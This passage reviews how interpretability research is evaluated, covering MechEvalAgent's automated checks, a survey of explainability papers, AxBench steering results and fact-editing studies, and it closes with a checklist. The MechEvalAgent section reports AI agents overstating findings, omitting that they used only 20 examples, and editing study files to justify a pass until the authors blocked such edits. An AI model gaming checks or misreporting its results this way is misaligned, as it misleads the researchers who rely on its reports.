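| Type of study | Example | Checks passed | Average time for a human reviewer |
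|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent repeats published research | The indirect-object circuit | 75.0% | 1.0 hours |
| An AI agent investigates an open question | How a model represents sarcasm | 75.7% | 2.3 hours |
| People's own published research | Locating and editing facts in GPT models | 78.9% | 3.35 hours |

The system answers a list of yes-or-no questions about each study. To test coherence, it compares the plan, code, results and conclusions. To test reproducibility, it runs the code and then has an agent repeat the experiment without seeing the original report. Another agent checks whether the numbers match to within 5%. The system also checks whether the finding holds for at least one new example and one other model.

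Over 90% of the studies failed at least one check for reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one for coherence. These figures may overstate the problem. The system checked every study three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. The reproducibility checks also cover redundant code, so a study could fail one without having a wrong result. AI agents produced 20 of the 30 studies, so the totals are weak evidence about research by people.

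The most common failure was the lack of error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests in 80% of the studies, including all 20 by AI agents. One agent repeated the indirect-object study and wrote that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72. In a study of unanswerable questions, ablating the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

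Among published projects, one repository lacked the code for two evaluations described in its paper, and another contained a notebook file that wouldn't open.

Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 others. Some of the 51 probably reflect different readings of the checklist, since human and system judgments of what counts as redundant code often differed. Each study had only one human reviewer, one of the paper's own authors, so nobody knows how many of the 51 a second reviewer would have found.

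Running the code clearly mattered, though. Versions of the system that read only the report, or read the code without running it, agreed with the human reviewers about 45% of the time on average, compared with over 80% for the full system. In early runs, the agents sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues had to block such edits. Automated checks are therefore useful for finding faults that a person can confirm, but a pass is weaker evidence.

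### What explainability papers contribute

Readers can use a paper's code to check whether a result is reproducible, but not whether the paper has defined what its explanations should achieve. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (July 2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue that researchers keep producing new methods before settling that goal. The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. As a check, they repeated the analysis on papers from ACL 2025, where they identified 108 of the 1,978 accepted papers as relevant.

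| What the paper claims to do | Machine learning conferences | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% | 66.1% |
| Give a formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% | 3.6% |
| Test explanations in a user study | 11% | 19.6% |
| Test whether explanations are faithful | 56% | 55.4% |

The imbalance between methods and definitions is so large that it would remain even with considerable error, but the small percentages are less certain. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, and the 12% error rate is about as large as the shares of papers with definitions or user studies. The ACL percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of papers out of 108. They do fit a total of 56, so they may describe only part of the sample.

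A lack of user studies matters most when a paper claims to help people. Moshkovitz and colleagues aim their criticism mainly at such papers and exempt most research that studies a model's internals for scientific reasons. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 44.1% said the method had helped significantly, and the same share said they hadn't known how to check the quality of the explanations.

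### Whether research has to be useful

Orgad and colleagues argue that usefulness should be one of the field's main standards. They call a study actionable if its findings guide decisions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as making a model safer. They grade actionability on how precisely a study describes the action to take and how well it tests that action. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable.

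Orgad and colleagues also report an opposing view from David Bau, who argued in a 2025 essay that curiosity should drive research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. One of their own examples supports him, since basic research on induction heads later influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. They accept that exploratory work has value and need not be useful immediately. The remaining dispute is over how much reviewers should reward understanding that has no stated use.

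Steering provides a practical test. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning on the models Gemma-2-2B and 9B. For each of two layers in each model, they took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make the model include them while it followed ordinary instructions. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

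score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't score well by producing nonsense that contains the concept.

In AxBench, prompting steered models best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. The benchmark also tested whether methods could detect a concept in a text, and some simple methods based on representations did best at this. One of them subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. A new method from Wu and colleagues, which learns a single direction from labelled examples, was competitive at both tasks. AxBench is therefore strong evidence against using a sparse autoencoder to steer the models it tested, but not against using a model's internals in general.

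A later study suggests that part of the problem was choosing the wrong features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled sparse autoencoder features using online forum posts that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They kept the features that best matched a tag and showed signs of affecting the output, then tuned the steering strength for each one. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still not as well as prompting.

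This is only a partial rebuttal. Jørgensen and Hansen steered models towards topics for which they had found a good feature, whereas a developer usually starts with the topic and may find no such feature. They also suggest that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a fair point about what sparse autoencoders can do, but they largely concede that it doesn't help a developer who needs the best tool.

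Research on editing facts in language models shows that the link between understanding a model and controlling it can be weak, even when both seem to succeed. Researchers had used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers that seemed to hold a fact, and then edited weights in those layers to replace it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the tracing results did not predict which layers were best to edit, and that edits could succeed in layers where tracing had not located the fact.

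The two results are compatible because tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where restoring an activation brings back the right answer, while editing shows where a change in the weights can override it. A new fact written into one layer may outweigh information that the model normally retrieves in another. But the finding undermines the common argument that a fact must be stored where an edit succeeds, as well as the reverse argument that a developer should edit wherever the fact is located.

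It also complicates the case for judging research by its results. Orgad and colleagues' list of the field's successes includes editing methods based on the idea that feed-forward blocks store facts, but the edits could be useful even if that idea is wrong. Joshi and colleagues add that success on a test task is little evidence of success under new conditions unless it rules out explanations that would fail under those conditions. They cite work in which edits stopped working when the prompt was paraphrased.

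Claims about usefulness should therefore be tested in practical use. If a paper claims that a feature gives developers control over a model, it should compare that control with the control a well-written prompt gives. If it claims only that the feature takes part in a computation, the claim can hold even if a prompt controls the model better, but it still has to pass the relevant causal tests.

### A short checklist

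A reader can apply these six questions to any of the tasks. The examples return to the head that supposedly stores capitals.

1. Target: what exactly does the study explain? "The model's answers to 'The capital of … is'" is specific enough to test, while "geographical knowledge" isn't.
2. Contrast: compared with what? The head might favour Canberra over Sydney, or only make any Australian city more likely.
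3. Control: would the same procedure give a similar result where the claimed effect is absent, for instance with a different head or a question about currencies?
4. Simple baseline: does a cheaper method do as well? If the aim is to correct the answers, the baseline is an instruction in the prompt.
5. New data: does the result hold for countries and wordings that the researchers didn't use to find the head?
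6. Scope of the claim: does the conclusion stay within the models, prompts and level of evidence tested? A patching result from one model on one template doesn't show how language models store facts.
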